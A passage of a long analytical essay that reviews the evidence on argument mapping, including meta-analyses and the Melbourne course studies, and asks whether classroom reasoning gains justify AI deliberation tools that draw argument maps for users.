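# Does visually structuring arguments improve reasoning enough to justify AI deliberation tools?

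## What is an argument map, and what would AI tools do with it?

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning for and against a claim. Each claim sits in a box, or node, and lines show which claims support or oppose others. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) describes mapping mainly as a way to teach reasoning in the classroom, and reported gains on reasoning tests are large in courses that rely on it. Developers now cite these results in support of AI deliberation tools, in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, drafts, organises or summarises arguments for people forming a view or making a decision. Whether these tools would produce similar gains depends largely on who draws the map and what everyone else does with it.

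### Drawing one

Here is a short argument of the kind someone might make at a council meeting:

> The council should build a protected bike lane on Mill Street. The street has more cycling accidents than any other in town, and protected lanes prevent accidents. A lane would also bring trade to the shops, because cyclists stop more often than drivers do. But the lane would narrow the road, and ambulances use Mill Street to reach the hospital.

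The mapmaker first looks for the main conclusion, the claim that everything else bears on, and puts it in a box at the top. Here it is the opening sentence. The mapmaker then separates reasons from objections. The points about accidents and trade are reasons for the lane, and the points about the narrower road and the ambulances are objections to it.

The third step is less obvious. The accident record is a reason to build a lane only if lanes prevent accidents, and the fact that lanes prevent accidents is a reason to build one here only if Mill Street has accidents to prevent. These two claims are co-premises, meaning they support the conclusion only together, so they share one bracket. The claim about trade supports the conclusion on its own, so it gets a separate bracket, and the claim that cyclists stop more often goes underneath to support it.

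That leaves the objection, which has a hole in it. A narrower road and a hospital route add up to a problem only if the narrowing would slow the ambulances down. The speaker never said so, and the mapmaker adds it. In words, the finished map looks like this:

- The council should build a protected bike lane on Mill Street.
  - *Because* the street has more cycling accidents than any other in town, *and* protected lanes prevent accidents.
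  - *Because* a lane would bring trade to the shops.
    - *Because* cyclists stop more often than drivers do.
  - *However*, a lane would narrow the road, *and* ambulances use Mill Street to reach the hospital, *and* (unstated) a narrower road would slow the ambulances.

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), students drew maps of philosophy papers. The maps used green brackets for reasons, red brackets for objections and a dashed border for unstated claims. The dashed box is often the most useful. Once the unstated claim "a narrower road would slow the ambulances" has a box, somebody can ask whether it is true, and perhaps point out that an ambulance could drive down the bike lane.

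Real texts are harder to map than the Mill Street example. In *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, Reed, Walton and Macagno map a magazine-style advertisement that urges dieters to drink milk. They find eight stated claims and add two unstated ones, including the premise that the reader wants to lose weight. They also find a second argument near the end, about milk's other benefits, which has nothing to do with dieting. Words like "and" or "because" help show where claims connect, but often there are no such words and the analyst has to judge what the writer meant. Two careful people can therefore draw different maps of the same text. Even in the Mill Street example, one mapmaker might add the premise that the council ought to care about the shops' trade, while another might leave it out as too obvious.

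### Looser relatives

Several other formats are also called argument maps, and they don't all record the same things. The simplest, used by the debate website Kialo, is the pro-and-con tree, which lists points for and against a claim and lets each point have its own pros and cons. The tree has no brackets for co-premises, so the accident record and the effect of protected lanes would appear as two separate points in favour. A reader who learned that protected lanes prevent hardly any accidents would cross off the second point and keep the first, whereas on the strict map they would cross off the whole reason.

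In 1958, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a different scheme, which sorts statements by their role in an argument. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the six roles with a similar dispute over bike lanes. The *claim* is that the city should add protected lanes, and the *grounds* are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. The *warrant* is the rule that makes this evidence relevant, namely that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of a crash. *Backing*, such as safety studies, supports the warrant rather than the claim. A *qualifier* limits the claim ("especially on busy urban corridors"), and a *rebuttal* describes a case where it may fail, such as a street where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access. The scheme makes it easy to accept someone's evidence and still dispute the step from evidence to conclusion. On a strict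 map, that step usually appears as another co-premise in a dashed box.

The issue-position-argument format, known as IBIS (issue-based information system), starts from a question, such as "What should the council do about Mill Street?", instead of a conclusion. Possible positions go under the question (build the lane, lower the speed limit, leave the street alone), and the arguments for and against each position go under that position. This format suits a group that has not yet settled on a proposal, but it records less about each argument, since a box marked "pro" need not show which premises the argument depends on.

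The best-known mapping courses taught something close to the strict map, while AI tools draw on all of these formats.

### From logic textbooks to software

The technique is about two hundred years old, though people ignored it for much of that time. Reed and colleagues trace it to Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop whose textbook *Elements of Logic* first appeared in 1826. Whately suggested drawing an argument as a tree, with the "Ultimate Conclusion" at the root and the premises that prove it branching off below. In the 1910s the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew elaborate charts of the evidence in trials, but few lawyers adopted them. Monroe Beardsley brought diagrams back into logic teaching in 1950 with numbered circles and arrows. Toulmin followed in 1958, and in 1976 Michael Scriven made counterarguments and missing premises a regular part of the diagram.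 Among the software tools that followed, gIBIS (1988) let small groups build an IBIS graph together, Belvedere brought diagrams into school science, Araucaria helped researchers analyse transcripts, and Compendium continued the IBIS approach. At the University of Melbourne, van Gelder's group developed Reason!Able and its successor Rationale for teaching critical thinking. Scheuer, Loll and colleagues (2010) analysed 50 systems in their review of the field, *Computer-supported argumentation*. Van Gelder credits software with much of the technique's popularity, since redrawing a large map by hand is tedious.

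### Who does the drawing

Scheuer and colleagues sorted these programs partly by how much the user has to supply. In some, users write every claim themselves. In Araucaria, they take claims from a text and arrange them. One version of Belvedere provided ready-made claims for students to choose from and connect. A language model can also do the choosing and connecting, giving the user a complete map.

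Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, present a chat system of this kind, which puts an argument map next to each answer. In their demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request in one month. In the first accepted map, the case for taking on the review has a strength of 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated the spare capacity available and raises the confidence of the box for spare capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which increases the strength to 52%. The model then redraws the map in response, and the strength ends at 63%.

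Other tools leave more of the work to people. In GroundWork, the model extracts claims and evidence from a set of documents and proposes changes to a working map, but no change takes effect until a person accepts it. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) has participants write their own prose while one AI agent asks them questions. A second agent turns the prose into a personal map, and a third merges everyone's contributions into a map for the group. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) puts the user in a discussion with several language models and offers argument maps alongside it. Some advocates are attracted by the scale that AI tools would allow. *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, by justjamiejoyce, describes using automated research tools to map society-wide debates at ten times the size of earlier maps.

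"Using argument maps" can mean map-making, which is constructing a map oneself, or map-reading, which is studying a map that another person or a machine has made. Cullen and colleagues' students made maps. For twelve weeks, they spent about five and a half hours a week outside class on mapping exercises and got detailed feedback on drafts, while their instructors rarely explained the readings to them. A Glassbox user who never edits the boxes is only reading a map.

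### How researchers measure the benefit

Researchers report the results of courses as effect sizes, and the same course can have several, depending on the comparison. If a mapping class averages 20 on a 40-question test in September and 23 in December, its pre-post gain, the change in one group from before the course to after it, is 3 points. If students' scores have a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5 points, dividing the gain by it gives an effect size of 0.6. This division makes results from different tests comparable. Effect sizes are written as *d*, or as *g* with a small correction, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the Melbourne studies, van Gelder converts a rise in scores of around 20% to an effect size of about 0.87.

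Students would have gained some of those 3 points anyway, as they matured and learned from other courses. Suppose a second group takes no mapping course and goes from 20 to 21. The class has then gained 2 points more than that group, or 0.4. If a lottery assigned students to the groups, this is a randomised trial. If enrolment rules or the students themselves decided, it is a quasi-experiment, and the groups may have differed from the start in ways the first test did not measure. Cullen and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment in which the university's ordinary admissions process filled their seminar. They recruited comparison students mainly from people who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place.

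Even the 0.4 can't be credited to the diagram alone, because the mapping class also spent a term analysing arguments with a teacher's supervision. Isolating the diagram's effect requires an active control, a group that gets the same practice and attention without the diagram, for example by analysing the same texts in prose. If that group improves from 20 to 22.5 and the mapping class still averages 23 in December, the diagram adds half a point, an effect size of 0.1. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

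A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The analyst selects studies by fixed criteria, converts each result to an effect size, and averages the effect sizes, giving larger studies more weight. For example, if studies are weighted by number of students, a study of 100 students with an effect of 0.2 and a study of 25 with an effect of 0.7 average to 0.3, whereas the simple average is 0.45. Analysts often use more elaborate weights based on the same idea. Pooling reduces noise, but it can't supply a comparison group that the original studies lacked.

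Much of the mapping research relies on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST), which is multiple-choice. Another test that comes up often is LSAT Logical Reasoning, the part of the US law school admission test in which candidates analyse short arguments.

### The inference from classroom to software

Advocates of AI-drawn maps often argue that because training in map-making raises reasoning scores, tools that supply maps will improve people's judgement. Nowak and colleagues come close to saying this outright. They cite a study of students' memory and comprehension and a meta-analysis of visualisation tools in higher education, and conclude that maps are a natural format for reasoning that people must "understand and check". Their own experiments instead tested whether reasoning through maps makes the model's answers less accurate. They found no systematic loss of accuracy, though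 two map formats lowered one model's score by about five points on one benchmark. They have left testing whether the maps help people spot errors to future work. Bhatia and colleagues also cite classroom research on comprehension, and have not yet tested whether their system improves learning.

The first step in the inference is from making maps to reading them. According to van Gelder, the most common exercise in a mapping course is to work out the map of a short text, and even trained philosophers can find this surprisingly hard. In Guided Sensemaking, an agent works out the map instead. Its designers borrow a distinction between "complementary" tools, which leave people more capable, and "competitive" tools, which do the job for them and transfer no skill, and they call their agents complementary. That seems fair for the agent that asks questions, but less so for the one that draws the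 map.

How much is lost depends on why mapping works, and van Gelder wrote that little research had addressed this. One explanation he considers is that diagrams make up for weaknesses in how people handle complex reasoning unaided. If so, people should benefit from reading maps as well as making them. Another is that practice with maps builds mental templates for the structure of arguments, which a glance at a finished map is unlikely to do. Research on concept maps, which link ideas rather than claims, suggests that reading maps does help. A 2017 meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.72 for making them and 0.43 for studying them, each against its own comparison groups.

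The outcome also differs, because a test at the end of a course measures what students can do without a map, whereas a deliberation tool is meant to help people while they are looking at one. For a voter, it could be enough if the map helped them judge a proposal better, even if they learned nothing lasting from it.

A machine then makes the inference instead of a human mapmaker. A teacher can check a student's map of a published article against the article, but there may be nothing to check a map of a chatbot's answer against except more output from the same model. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who turn a model's explanations into argument maps in *Graphionale*, warn that the graphic form may make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is.

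An AI tool that corrected maps people had drawn themselves would not require both leaps, so the classroom evidence would apply to it much more directly. In 2015, Van Gelder called for this kind of automated feedback because few instructors can give it.

### What would justify the tools

A fair test compares the map with what people would otherwise use. For someone consulting a language model, that is the same content as plain text or a list of pros and cons, which the model can produce just as easily. The choice of comparison can change the verdict. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) breaks down the results of that 2017 meta-analysis by what the other group did. The advantage of concept maps was 1.05 over lectures and discussions, 0.48 over outlines, 0.43 over lists and 0.29 over studying a text. A developer who quoted only the first figure would be accurate but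 would mislead anyone choosing between a map and prose.

The benefit also has to reach ordinary users, such as someone with ten minutes to spare before a council vote. Cullen and colleagues studied first-year Princeton students who had applied for a demanding seminar, and Vink and colleagues tried GroundWork with four professionals, so their results may not apply to such users.

Argument maps have two drawbacks to weigh against the benefit. The first is that they take time. Scheuer and colleagues list the loss of overview in large maps as a known weakness of the graph format, and report that the designers of one legal tool dropped graphs because lawyers strongly preferred threaded text. The second is that the tool may open new routes for influence. Whoever draws the Mill Street map decides whether the ambulances get a box, and a reader who sees only the finished diagram can't easily notice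 that they are missing.

The effect size that makes a tool worthwhile depends on how much effort the tool takes to use and whether it biases decisions. A gain of 0.1 over plain text might justify an optional view that opens with one click, provided the map is no more slanted than the text it replaces. The same gain would be too small to justify spending an hour learning the notation, especially if the map also biased the decision.

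## What do the meta-analyses say about reasoning gains?

The most direct estimate comes from van Gelder, who pooled 26 studies of one-semester critical thinking courses that taught with argument maps. The average pre-post gain, weighted by study size, was about 0.7. In the 15 courses that van Gelder classed as high-intensity, the average was 0.85.

All 26 courses lasted a semester, so "intensity" means how much mapping students did and how well their teachers knew the technique. In a high-intensity course, mapping was the main activity, students did a lot of it as homework, and the instructors were skilled mappers. Van Gelder gives no separate averages for the medium- and low-intensity courses, but his two figures imply that those 11 courses together averaged about 0.5, if the studies were of similar size.

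These gains were measured without a comparison group. A large randomised trial would provide one, but van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run such a trial. It would require a university to teach two versions of the same subject, assign students to them at random, and keep the content and the students' motivation alike in both. Van Gelder instead compared his averages with gains that other researchers had found among students who took no mapping course.

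### Subtracting a baseline

Van Gelder estimated the reasoning gain from an ordinary semester at university as 0.11, a figure from C. Alvarez's 2007 master's thesis, which pooled earlier studies. Subtracting this from 0.7 leaves about 0.6 for mapping courses as a whole, and subtracting it from 0.85 leaves a little over 0.7 for the high-intensity ones.

Van Gelder compared mapping with other ways of teaching critical thinking by using a 2008 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, which covered 117 studies and found an average effect of 0.34. Both mapping averages are at least twice that. He concluded that mapping courses appear "substantially more effective" than critical thinking instruction in general, though he allowed that another specific method might do as well.

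The first of these baselines could be wrong without changing mapping's advantage much. Van Gelder also cites a large American study by Arum and Roksa, who found a gain of 0.18 over two years of college. That is only about 0.05 a semester, which would put mapping courses 0.65 ahead. By contrast, Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, concluded from a meta-analysis that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college experience. If the true gain were 0.2 a semester, nearly double Alvarez's estimate, mapping courses would still be 0.5 ahead.

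It matters more that the baselines come from different students who took different tests. The same improvement can give different effect sizes because the spread of scores varies between groups of students. Suppose two classes each improve by 3 points on the same test. The effect size is 0.6 in a class with a standard deviation of 5 points, but 0.75 in a class where students are closer in ability and the standard deviation is 4. Subtracting 0.11 from each would leave 0.49 and 0.64, even though the students in both classes learned the same amount.

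Effort can also distort the subtraction. Students in the Melbourne studies had a reason to try, because the better of their two test scores could earn them 5% of their course mark. Van Gelder warns that students will seem to have learned less than they did if they slack off on the second test, and more if they slack off on the first. If students in the ordinary-semester studies had no such incentive, differences in effort could explain some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.7.

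The comparison with 0.34 has a more basic flaw. Abrami and colleagues pooled studies with several designs, and in many of them the researchers had already subtracted a comparison group's gain. Van Gelder's 0.7 has no such gain subtracted, so comparing the two figures overstates mapping's advantage by an amount that still has to be estimated.

### How much the missing control groups matter

Abrami and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2015, with results broken down by study design. One-group pre-post studies had an average effect of 0.39, quasi-experiments 0.33 and true (randomised) experiments 0.30. The first two averages are each based on more than 360 results and the third on 128. These figures come from a handout accompanying *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a short review of the meta-analysis for teachers. Clearing House Unterricht published both.

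These differences are statistically significant but small. Across hundreds of results on critical thinking teaching, the average effect is only 0.09 lower in randomised studies than in studies with no control group, so the lack of control groups is not enough reason by itself to dismiss the 0.7. The 0.09 is also close to Alvarez's 0.11, as we would expect if control groups mainly remove the normal gain from a few months of education. If mapping studies followed the same pattern, a randomised trial of these courses would find an effect of roughly 0.55 to 0.6 compared with no special teaching.

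They may not behave like the rest, though. The three averages come from different courses, so they don't show what would happen if researchers measured one course in all three ways. Abrami and colleagues screened out studies with weaker designs or tests before drawing their conclusions. The 341 results they kept, from quasi-experiments and true experiments with standardised tests, averaged 0.30. This screening would have excluded pre-post gains of the kind van Gelder pooled. Schoenherr, Strohmaier and Schukajlow (2024) pooled 41 studies on the use of diagrams and other visual aids in mathematics teaching, and found higher effects in quasi-experiments. Design may matter more in research on visual methods than in research on critical thinking courses in general.

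The 2015 figures allow a fairer comparison because they include a separate average for one-group studies. The table shows van Gelder's two averages minus each baseline.

| Baseline | All 26 mapping studies (0.70) | 15 high-intensity studies (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary semester at university (0.11) | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Critical thinking teaching, all designs, 2008 (0.34) | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Critical thinking teaching, one-group studies only, 2015 (0.39) | 0.31 | 0.46 |

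The bottom row compares raw gains and shows mapping courses about 0.3 ahead of other critical thinking teaching. A second comparison gives a similar difference. Among the better-quality studies in the 2015 meta-analysis, teaching that lasted one semester had an effect of 0.27 over its comparison groups. Mapping courses have an effect of 0.59 after subtracting Alvarez's baseline, which is 0.32 higher. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both comparisons start from the same 0.7, and the 2015 figures cover everyone from primary school pupils to adults.

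Most of this advantage comes from the high-intensity courses. If the other 11 did average about 0.5, they were only 0.1 ahead of the one-group studies of ordinary critical thinking teaching. The high-intensity courses had more homework and more expert teachers as well as more maps, so the averages don't show whether the diagrams or the practice and feedback produced the larger gains.

Gains of this size are not unique to mapping. The individual results behind the 2008 average of 0.34 had a standard deviation of 0.61. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter were above 0.7, although chance variation in small studies would account for part of that. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the most effective approach combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring, and had an effect of 0.57 compared with individual study. That nearly equals the 0.59 for mapping courses, and it comes from studies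 with comparison groups. The figure rests on only 19 results, so it is not firm either, but the approach is a good candidate for the rival method van Gelder said he could not rule out.

### Short courses or intensive ones?

A newer meta-analysis, *The Effects of Argument Visualization Tools on Higher Education Learning Outcomes* (Lin, Chang, Lin and Ryoo, 2026), points to different conditions for success. It pooled 14 studies of software for drawing arguments. According to Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU, 2026), where Ryoo teaches, the tools significantly improved students' critical thinking and academic writing. Multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language benefited most. Students also improved more when they used the tools alongside focused, step-by-step instruction than when they used them throughout a course.

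FDU's announcement gives the direction of these results but no effect size. A statistically significant improvement is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and its effect size could be 0.2 or 0.9. The announcement therefore neither confirms nor undercuts the 0.7.

The finding about focused instruction conflicts less than it seems to with van Gelder's finding that the most intensive courses had the largest gains, because the two made different comparisons. Van Gelder sorted semester-long courses by how much mapping they contained, and had no shorter courses to compare them with. If students drew a small map every other week from September to December, with little feedback, van Gelder would call the course low-intensity, Lin and colleagues would presumably count it as whole-course use, and both would expect modest results. A concentrated three-week block with an expert teacher could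 do well by both standards.

Still, it would be surprising if three weeks of mapping did more for general reasoning than a semester of it. Abrami and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern. Critical thinking lessons that lasted two days or less had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for those that lasted longer but less than a semester, 0.27 for a semester, and 0.23 for anything longer. The differences were not statistically significant, and the 0.66 comes from only 13 results. Students may forget, or get bored. Without direct evidence, it seems likelier that researchers who run short studies tend to test students straight afterwards on something close to what they just practised. At the end of a semester, students are more likely to face a general test full of unfamiliar material.

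Short studies are also cheap, so researchers can run many small ones and publish only those that find gains. This could make short courses look more effective than longer ones even if they taught no more per hour.

Van Gelder saw the relation between intensity and gains as a reason for optimism. He noted that even the most demanding mapping courses were only somewhat harder than a normal undergraduate subject, and he guessed that more intense training could bring gains of one to two standard deviations. But students who enrol in a demanding course, and teachers who can run one, may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the number of maps. To find out whether length or intensity helps, researchers would have to randomly assign students to shorter and longer versions of one course and give them all the same test some weeks later.

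The answer affects how strongly the classroom results support using AI deliberation tools. Few people will take a semester-long course before opening one, but many might sit through an hour of instruction.

### Are learners of English a special case?

Learners of English may benefit more because many of these studies measure writing. In *Argument mapping as a pre-writing activity*, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a quasi-experiment with 190 undergraduates who were learning English as a foreign language. The students used a tool called the Dialectical Map to prepare for writing argumentative essays. Someone writing an essay in a second language has to find the words and organise the argument at the same time, and a map lets them organise the argument first. That helps, but a better essay in English need not mean that the student reasons better, because the same student might have made a good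 argument in Chinese without the map.

The quality of research in these classrooms is another reason for caution. El Soufi and See, in *Does explicit teaching of critical thinking improve critical thinking skills*, reviewed 36 experiments and quasi-experiments on teaching critical thinking to university students whose first language is not English. Almost all the researchers reported success. El Soufi and See rated each study on its design, size, dropout, choice of test and other features, and its weakest feature capped its overall rating. Most of the studies were small, flawed or both. Explicit teaching of general thinking skills had the best evidence, but even that was inconclusive.

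Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of two classes of 30 will be taught with maps. El Soufi and See treat this common design as a randomised trial with two participants rather than 60, because the students in each class share a teacher, a timetable and a mood, any of which could explain why one class did better. They left out studies about the use of technology, so their verdict doesn't cover mapping software directly. But mapping researchers often work in the same kind of classroom, and a meta-analysis that counted the 60 students as independent cases would give the study far too much weight.

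### What goes into the pool

The studies available for pooling are mostly small. In *Charting the field*, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) found 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, of which 26 had fewer than 50 participants and only 13 had more than 100. They classed 34 as quasi-experiments, four as qualitative, three as mixed methods, two as case studies, and two as having no clear design. They had no category for randomised trials or one-group studies. Yet they included the Melbourne research, which had no control group, so "quasi-experiment" may be a generous label in some cases.

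The 45 studies also measured different things. Fifteen used achievement tests, ranging from the CCTST to ordinary course grades. Seven used essays, and 14 used a mixture of measures. In the remaining nine, researchers judged students by their argument maps. Students who have practised mapping should draw better maps, so better maps are weak evidence that they would spot a bad argument in a newspaper. Only 18 of the 45 studies used the tools mainly to teach reasoning or argumentation, while 21 used them to plan essays or understand reading material.

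The type of measure can change the result. Tiruneh, Verburgh and Elen (2014), in *Effectiveness of Critical Thinking Instruction in Higher Education*, concluded that a course's measured effectiveness appeared to depend on whether researchers used standardised tests or their own. Clearing House Unterricht (2023) describes a related meta-analysis of software that supports students as they argue in groups. The software improved students' argumentation, with an effect size of 0.39 compared with groups that had no such support. Some of the pooled studies measured learning by testing what students knew about good arguments afterwards. Others counted the claims and justifications in the discussions themselves, which may instead reflect the help students had at the time.

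Chang and colleagues described the field without averaging its results, partly because they expected the studies to be too varied for a meta-analysis. Chang and Lin also co-wrote the meta-analysis of 14 studies. That is consistent with the earlier concern, since a smaller set of studies can be easier to compare, but the concern is still a reason not to treat any average from this field as precise.

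Small studies create a further problem when researchers or journals prefer positive results, a tendency known as publication bias. Suppose mapping has a true effect of 0.2, and many researchers test it with 20 students in a mapping group and 20 in a comparison group. With so few students, the measured effect varies a lot between studies and must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. Fewer than one study in ten will reach that by luck. If only those studies appear in journals, every published effect will be more than three times the true one. With 200 students in each group, an effect of about 0.2 is enough, so roughly half the studies will reach significance, and they will exaggerate the effect much less. Analysts call it a small-study effect when small studies in a field report larger effects than big ones, and a common cause is that nonsignificant results went unpublished.

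This is also why the near-universal success in El Soufi and See's review should worry readers. Even if a teaching method had a true effect of 0.5, a study comparing two groups of 20 students would show a significant benefit only about a third of the time. When almost every small study reports success, it is probably because some failed studies are missing or the criteria for success were lenient.

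Meta-analysts usually check for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so if they cluster on the high side, some of the low ones are probably missing. Analysts also report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average, and a measure of heterogeneity, which indicates whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Schoenherr and colleagues, for instance, report an average effect of 0.50 for visual aids in mathematics, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.63 and significant heterogeneity. The average is therefore fairly precise, but the effect in a particular classroom could be quite different.

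Van Gelder reports none of these for his 26 studies, and describes the analysis as work in progress. Many of the studies are unpublished. Including unpublished work is a standard defence against publication bias, because it can bring in failures that journals never printed, but outsiders can't examine how teachers ran those courses or how many students dropped out before the second test. Van Gelder also led the development of both the teaching method and the software, and teachers who were pleased with their results may have been more willing to send them to him. These problems aren't evidence that the 0.7 is wrong, but they do make the second digit of 0.85 unreliable, and an independent team working from the full list of studies might get a noticeably different average.

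### How far the averages go

The pooled gains are strong evidence that intensive mapping courses have some effect. Without one, a gain of 0.85 would require students in ordinary semesters to improve several times faster than Alvarez estimated, or biases much larger than those that separate one-group studies from experiments elsewhere in critical thinking research. A university that wants its students to score higher on reasoning tests by the end of a semester could reasonably try such a course.

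For someone choosing between mapping and another good critical thinking course, mapping's 0.3 lead over other teaching is a better starting point than its overall gain of 0.7, though even 0.3 may be too high for most institutions. The average depends on the mix of courses, and more than half of van Gelder's were high-intensity. If only a quarter had been, and the rest had averaged 0.5, the overall gain would have been about 0.6 and the lead about 0.2. Van Gelder also notes that instructors with strong mapping skills are in short supply.

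The averages also cover only gains measured by the end of the semester. Huber and Kuncel found that efforts to improve critical thinking across the whole college curriculum don't necessarily produce additional long-term gains. A mapping course might do better, but a test in the final week can't show whether its gains last.

All 26 of van Gelder's studies measured gains from a course in making argument maps, so even a precise average of their results can't show whether reading such maps helps people with no training.

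## Do the gains hold up with control groups, other teachers and other tests?

The best-documented results in van Gelder's pool come from the University of Melbourne, where his group built a first-year critical thinking course around its own mapping software. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) describes the 2002 and 2003 classes. Students had two lectures and a tutorial each week for twelve weeks, and did almost all their exercises in the software. Their average CCTST score rose 19%, from 18.8 to 22.4 out of 34. The effect size was 0.80, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 79th, and slightly below the 0.87 that van Gelder gave for these studies in 2015.

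The two classes had 292 students, and 60 of them missed at least one of the tests. If the students who skipped the second test were the ones who had lost interest, the average is somewhat too high. The study also had no control group, but the Melbourne researchers had tested some other classes.

### What students gained in other classes

*Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002* (Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues, 2002) reports CCTST results for three years of the mapping course and for three other courses, two of them at Monash University.

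| Class | Students | Gain in questions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping course, 2000 | 50 | 3.96 | 0.89 |
| Mapping course, 2001 | 114 | 3.98 | 0.89 |
| Mapping course, 2002 | 117 | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| Monash philosophy, 2001 | 61 | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| Monash philosophy with six weeks of traditional critical thinking, 2001 | 174 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Melbourne history and philosophy of science, 2001 | 42 | 1.50 | 0.34 |

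Weighted by class size, the mapping students gained 0.82 and the others 0.30, a difference of just over 0.5. Van Gelder and colleagues reached almost the same figure by estimating from older American studies that first-year students gain about 0.3 in a semester anyway, and crediting the remaining 0.5 to the course.

This baseline is nearly three times the 0.11 that van Gelder used in 2015. Using it reduces the advantage of high-intensity courses over an ordinary semester from 0.74 to 0.55. The larger baseline seems better for courses tested with the CCTST, because it includes any gain from taking that test twice.

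The comparison classes also have problems. In the two smaller ones, individual gains varied so much that students' first scores must have been almost unrelated to their second. Students who do well on a sound test usually do well again if they take it seriously both times, so perhaps many of these students weren't trying. Donohue and colleagues mention marks for good test scores only in the mapping classes. If the other students made less effort on the second test, the comparison overstates mapping's advantage. But the Monash class of 174 doesn't show this unusual variation, and its average gain was just as small.

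A 1999 comparison avoids one of these difficulties because van Gelder taught both classes. He taught the Melbourne course traditionally in the first semester and with a prototype of the mapping method in the second. Students took the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, another multiple-choice test. The 46 students in the traditional class gained 0.02, and the 53 in the mapping class gained 0.39. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. However, the two classes had different students and ran in different semesters, and van Gelder was not neutral between the methods.

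### A sceptic takes over the course

New methods often do well when taught by their inventors, who are enthusiastic and know the material better than anyone. Charles Twardy, a postdoctoral researcher, suspected that this "founder effect" explained most of the Melbourne gains. Colleagues at Monash had accepted a challenge to compare their teaching with Melbourne's on the CCTST. Their students started with slightly higher scores but improved far less. In 2002 Twardy took over the Melbourne lectures to find out why.

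According to Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), the new lecturer was inexperienced and taught the first half of the course poorly. The class still gained 0.72, compared with van Gelder's average of about 0.8. This is the 2002 class in the table, where a slightly different calculation gives 0.73. The drop from earlier years is small enough to be due to chance.

That is good evidence against the strongest version of the founder effect, in which the gains depend on van Gelder leading the class himself. It is weaker evidence that the course would work at a university with no connection to him, because Twardy used van Gelder's software, exercises and online lessons, and van Gelder still taught two of the nine weekly discussion groups. The students were also unusual, since Melbourne's arts faculty took roughly the top 7% of school leavers. The 2002 class makes up half of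 the sample in the 2004 paper, so Twardy's result and the published 0.80 are not independent.

Twardy also argued that the course did not teach to the test. In a typical CCTST question, students read that Susan and Andrew eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner, and work out what must follow. In a typical homework exercise, they mapped the argument in a newspaper passage. If mapping arguments improved their test scores, they had presumably learned something fairly general. Twardy was more cautious about the comparison between universities, conceding that the classes differed in material, lecturer, size, ability and motivation.

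### "Were they really doing enough?"

Other teachers had less success. In a 2006 blog post, van Gelder described the method as lots of practice using mapping software, and complained that outsiders kept trying to replicate the Melbourne results without the practice. Practice takes staff time, so universities tended to adopt the maps without enough practice. He advised anyone who came across a disappointing study to ask, "were they really doing enough?"

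This defence can be fair, because a drug that fails at a quarter of the recommended dose may still work at the full dose. The Melbourne data also give the defence some support. The software recorded how long students used it, and recorded hours correlated with gains at 0.31. A straight-line fit predicts that a student with no recorded practice would gain about 1.8 questions, not much more than the roughly 1.3 gained in the comparison classes. A course that kept the maps but dropped the homework could therefore expect a weak result.

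The evidence that gains rise steadily with practice is patchy, though. Van Gelder and colleagues had expected a stronger correlation, and keen students may both practise more and learn more from every lesson. Donohue and colleagues divided 47 of the 2002 students into four groups by hours of use. The heaviest users, who averaged 17 hours, gained 6.4 questions. But the lightest users gained 3.2 questions after about three hours, while the next group gained only 1.6 after seven. Some of this is noise, because each group had only 10 to 13 students and the researchers had trouble recording hours accurately. Still, the lightest users did about as well as the class average, which counts against the view that negligible practice brings negligible results.

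The defence makes the claim impossible to refute unless someone says beforehand how much practice is enough. Van Gelder's post gives no number of hours and names none of the failed replications, so readers can't check whether they included enough practice. The published figures also differ widely. The software recorded an average of 10 hours per student over the semester, while students in the 2003 class estimated that they spent 4.7 hours a week on the course, or about 56 hours in total. Someone who assigned 10 hours of mapping and found no benefit could therefore be told that students needed 56.

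*One intervention, several benefits* (2024), a study of an online course for teachers in Turkey, also criticizes earlier research for not fully describing how to set up mapping-based teaching.

A replicator could settle the matter by agreeing on the dose in advance. For example, a class might have to average 10 recorded hours, with written feedback on homework, and beat a comparison class by at least 0.3 on the CCTST. If the class received that dose but fell short of the 0.3 margin, van Gelder's defence would no longer apply.

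Advocates of AI deliberation tools can't blame weak results elsewhere on too little practice and also cite the Melbourne gains as evidence for the tools. If mapping works only with lots of practice, those gains give no reason to expect much from software that draws a map for someone who has never practised.

### An unfavourable review

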